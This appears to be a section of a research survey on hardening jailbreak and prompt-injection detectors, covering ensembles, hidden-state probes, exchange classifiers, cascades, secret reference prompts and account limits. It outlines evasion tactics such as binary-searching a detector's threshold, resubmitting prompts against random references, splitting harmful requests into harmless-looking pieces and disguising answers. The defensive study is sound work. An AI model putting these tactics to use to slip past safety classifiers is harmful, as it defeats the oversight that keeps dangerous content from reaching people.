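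## Ways to make a detector harder to evade

MTK held up better than four other detectors against attacks adapted to it, but an estimated 13% to 17% of attempts still worked and got past it. A defender can try to lower that figure by changing the detector or adding other safeguards.

### Combining detectors

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and an operator blocks every prompt that either of them flags. An attack gets through only if both miss it:

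$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses}) \times P(B\text{ misses} \mid A\text{ misses})$$

Suppose a prompt is flagged whenever either of two detectors flags it, and each detector misses 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same prompts. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If each flags 1% of benign prompts independently, together they flag almost 2%, so the operator has to raise both thresholds to get back to 1%, which gives up part of the gain in detection.

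Two detectors whose errors are independent on one set of prompts may make the same errors on another, and the attacker chooses the prompts. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past both detectors can write variations of it that both also miss.

An attacker may also find the first such prompt in fewer than the 100 tries that blind search would take on average at a 1% success rate. If they can tell which detector flagged a prompt, and can change what one detector measures without affecting the other, they can get past one in about ten tries and then the other in about ten more. A combination is much harder to evade if lowering one detector's score raises the other's. There is no evidence that CurvaLID's two measurements conflict in this way, and both come from the same small network.

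*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) argues for combining signals of very different kinds. It proposes seven techniques for detecting prompt injections, borrowed from fields such as forensic linguistics and bioinformatics, and has working code for four of them. The paper argues that improving one signal gains little against an attacker who studies it, whereas each independent signal adds a condition that the attacker must meet at the same time. It calls this strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one signal, but two easy conditions can be less of an obstacle than one difficult one.

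The paper's own tests confirm that single detectors are fragile. One detector, which compares a text with known attack phrases and allows for synonyms, caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks but none of the 20 adapted to evade it. Another, which looks for a change of writing style within a document, caught all 20 ordinary attacks but none of the 20 adapted to evade it. The complete system of 34 detectors caught all 20 attacks that had evaded the style detector.

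However, a trained text classifier in that system flagged all 20 by itself, and nobody had adapted the attacks to it. The other detectors caught 14 without it. The experiment shows that an attack on one detector doesn't necessarily defeat the others, but it didn't test attacks that targeted all of them. Adding the phrase-matching detector also raised false alarms on 339 harmless prompts from three to 13.

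*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides better evidence that different kinds of signal make different errors. It combines a text classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the protected model's hidden states by a learned weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, this measures how far the hidden state lies along one learned direction. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and classifier together also let through fewer attacks than either alone. But these were existing attacks, so the results don't show how well the combination would work against an attacker who targeted both parts.

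Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked when they combined several detectors. The detectors in their study whose designs are published were small text classifiers trained in much the same way, so they probably made many of the same errors. The result is therefore stronger evidence against combining similar detectors than against combining different ones.

### More layers, and ranks instead of distances

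If a detector reads every layer of a model, an attacker can't hide the harmful signal in an unmonitored layer. But 32 layers don't provide 32 independent tests, because each layer computes its hidden state from the previous layer's output. Zhang and colleagues found that MTK still performed well with only the deeper half of the layers, so much of the information in the earlier half is probably redundant.

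Reading more layers helps against existing attacks. In Cunningham and colleagues' static test, a probe that read all the layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. It is less certain that reading more layers makes an adaptive attack much harder, since HiddenDetect read 14 layers and still failed.

Replacing distances with ranks mostly hides the score from a gradient search, but an attacker can still try to change the distances that determine the ranks. Ranks can also make the attacker's task easier. Suppose one prompt is 1 unit from the nearest benign reference and 5 from the nearest harmful one, while another prompt is 40 units from the nearest benign reference and 41 from the nearest harmful one. The benign reference ranks first in both cases, although a detector based on distance would flag the second prompt as an outlier. Zhang and colleagues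 acknowledge that rank may not be the best measure of closeness. A detector that used both ranks and distances would at least require the attacker to satisfy both criteria.

### Secret or random reference prompts

PromptLID and MTK both compare a new prompt with a set of reference prompts, which the operator could keep secret. Keeping this set secret is more practical than keeping the whole design secret, because the set is easier to replace if it leaks. Munirathinam similarly assumes that attackers know a detector's code and thresholds but not the data specific to one installation.

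However, the attacker may not need the exact set, because two large samples of ordinary prompts from similar sources will often produce similar neighbourhoods. The adaptive attack on GeoDetect, for example, largely defeated neighbour distance on Flickr30k even though the attacker had a different set of clean images. An unusual reference set would be harder to imitate, but it would represent ordinary prompts less well and cause more false alarms.

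Repeated queries can reveal more, because each answer shows whether a prompt's score is above or below the threshold. If an attacker has 1,000 versions of a text that change gradually from harmless to flagged, and the verdict changes only once, binary search can find where it changes in about ten queries. Many such results would let the attacker train a copy of the detector without seeing a reference prompt.

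The operator could instead draw a new random reference set for every prompt. An attacker would then learn less from each verdict, but could submit the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt has a 10% chance of passing each time, 22 submissions give it about a 90% chance of passing at least once. The operator can prevent this by always using the same references for the same text, but a trivial rewording would still get a new draw. Random draws also make the scores of benign prompts less stable.

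There seem to be no published tests of random reference prompts in a text detector. The nearest evidence comes from an attack on MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time without knowledge of it, so secrecy helped but did not stop most attacks.

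### Retraining on prompts that got through

An operator who discovers evasive prompts can add them to the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to do this quickly. Anthropic's developers write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what is permitted and forbidden. A language model then writes examples of both, and further programs translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. When a new threat appears, they can revise the rules and generate new training data. In an automated test that included new kinds of jailbreak, the protected model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

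Attackers can adapt to each new version of a detector, though. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that trained the protected model itself on existing attacks. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against one from a reported 2% to 96%, and always succeeded against another. In image research, training on attacks has made models meaningfully robust only when the training process keeps searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds it searches for.

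Another limit of retraining a geometric detector is that it can only change which values the detector flags, not what it measures. Suppose attackers find prompts whose PromptLID and TextCurv fall in a range that also contains 5% of benign prompts. The operator can either let those attacks through or flag the whole range and accept the false alarms. If the attackers then move to a range that contains 20% of benign prompts, flagging it would cause far more false alarms. A text classifier has access to the full wording, so retraining it may find a new difference between the attacks and the benign prompts.

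Nearest-neighbour detectors have the same problem, because each evasive prompt the operator adds as a known attack can cause alarms on harmless prompts near it. This is the reverse of the trade-off in the OR-Bench comparison, where extra harmless prompts made most detectors catch fewer jailbreaks.

### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

The first Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The answer classifier updated its prediction with each new token and could stop the answer partway through. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all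 ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

The 3,000 hours were spent testing that prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than a usable service could. The later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, but its robustness figures come from automated tests.

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in such classifiers. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

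Evasion also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that used such methods. If an attack greatly reduces accuracy, the model's answers may be of little use to the attacker, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce it less.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

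Running an exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a test that needs less in front of it. In the final version, the linear probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The probe adds almost no compute because the protected model has already computed the hidden states. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

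*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models. It reports that consulting a language model in the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure gave fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error are wide.

A cheap first stage saves money but doesn't by itself make the system harder to evade. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of attacks, and the second misses 10% of those it receives. The system then misses 2% + 98% × 10% = 11.8%, which is more than the second stage would miss alone. The first stage's threshold therefore has to be low enough that almost every attack reaches the second.

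Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
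| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is very large, and refusing 0.05% of traffic means about 500 refusals per million requests. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, the testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the last one on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The protected models also differed, as did some of the questions and rewards. Still, the table makes it unlikely that the cheaper system is much weaker than the first.

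A bounty programme can also miss attacks. No participant found a method that got the two-stage system that had no probe to answer all eight questions, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

These results are encouraging for detectors that use hidden states, but they provide little evidence about dimension, curvature or neighbours. The probe learned its direction from labelled harmful and harmless exchanges, and it uses the answer as well as the prompt. It was tested on its own only in static tests, where it almost matched the text classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The adaptive attackers faced the whole system, so we can't tell from their failures how much of the protection came from the probe.

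### Limits on queries and accounts

An attacker searching for a prompt that evades the detector usually fails many times first, and the operator can treat those failures as evidence. Munirathinam's system tracks the share of each source's prompts that score just below the threshold, and temporarily lowers the threshold for a source if its share gets too high. In a scripted test with a threshold of 0.7, ten prompts from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The system then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63, but passed a prompt with the same score from another source.

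The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it stops real attackers, who could spread their queries over many accounts or search for evasive prompts on a copy of the detector. The lower threshold will also affect honest users whose work often involves sensitive subjects. An operator can reduce what attackers learn by not revealing scores. Nasr and colleagues' automated search received each detector's confidence score, which a service need not disclose.

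Suspending accounts could make a search much harder. The testers of Anthropic's final system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. If the system had flagged nearly all of those attempts, and a service suspended accounts after 20 flags, the same search would have needed almost 10,000 accounts. This is an upper estimate, because a real attacker would use fewer queries than a tester with no such limit. The added difficulty also depends on how easily people can open new accounts, which has nothing to do with the detector.

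### What it costs to get through

A detector may still be worth having even if determined attackers can evade it. Many people will give up after an hour, and others will turn to an easier source of help. A long search also gives the operator more time to notice it. The benefit is smallest when one person can find a method and share it. A search that takes 30 hours at $100 an hour costs $3,000, but that is only $3 each if 1,000 people use the result. Blocking a method quickly therefore matters as much as making it slow to find.

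The time a successful attacker needed doesn't fully measure how hard a system is to evade, because it leaves out everyone who failed. For Anthropic's final system, the person who found the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. The first figure is closer to the time a very skilled attacker might need, and the second to the total time a group of mixed ability would spend before one of them succeeded. A good test would report what share of all attackers, including those who never succeed, break the system within 1, 10 and 100 hours, and how useful the answers they get are.

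Testers could measure what geometric features add by attacking the same system with and without them, at equal refusal rates. If the features halved the rate of successful attacks, testers would need roughly 70 successes in total to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With a system as hard to break as Anthropic's, that would take well over 100,000 hours. Adding the features to a weaker system would be more practical, because attacks would succeed often enough to compare.
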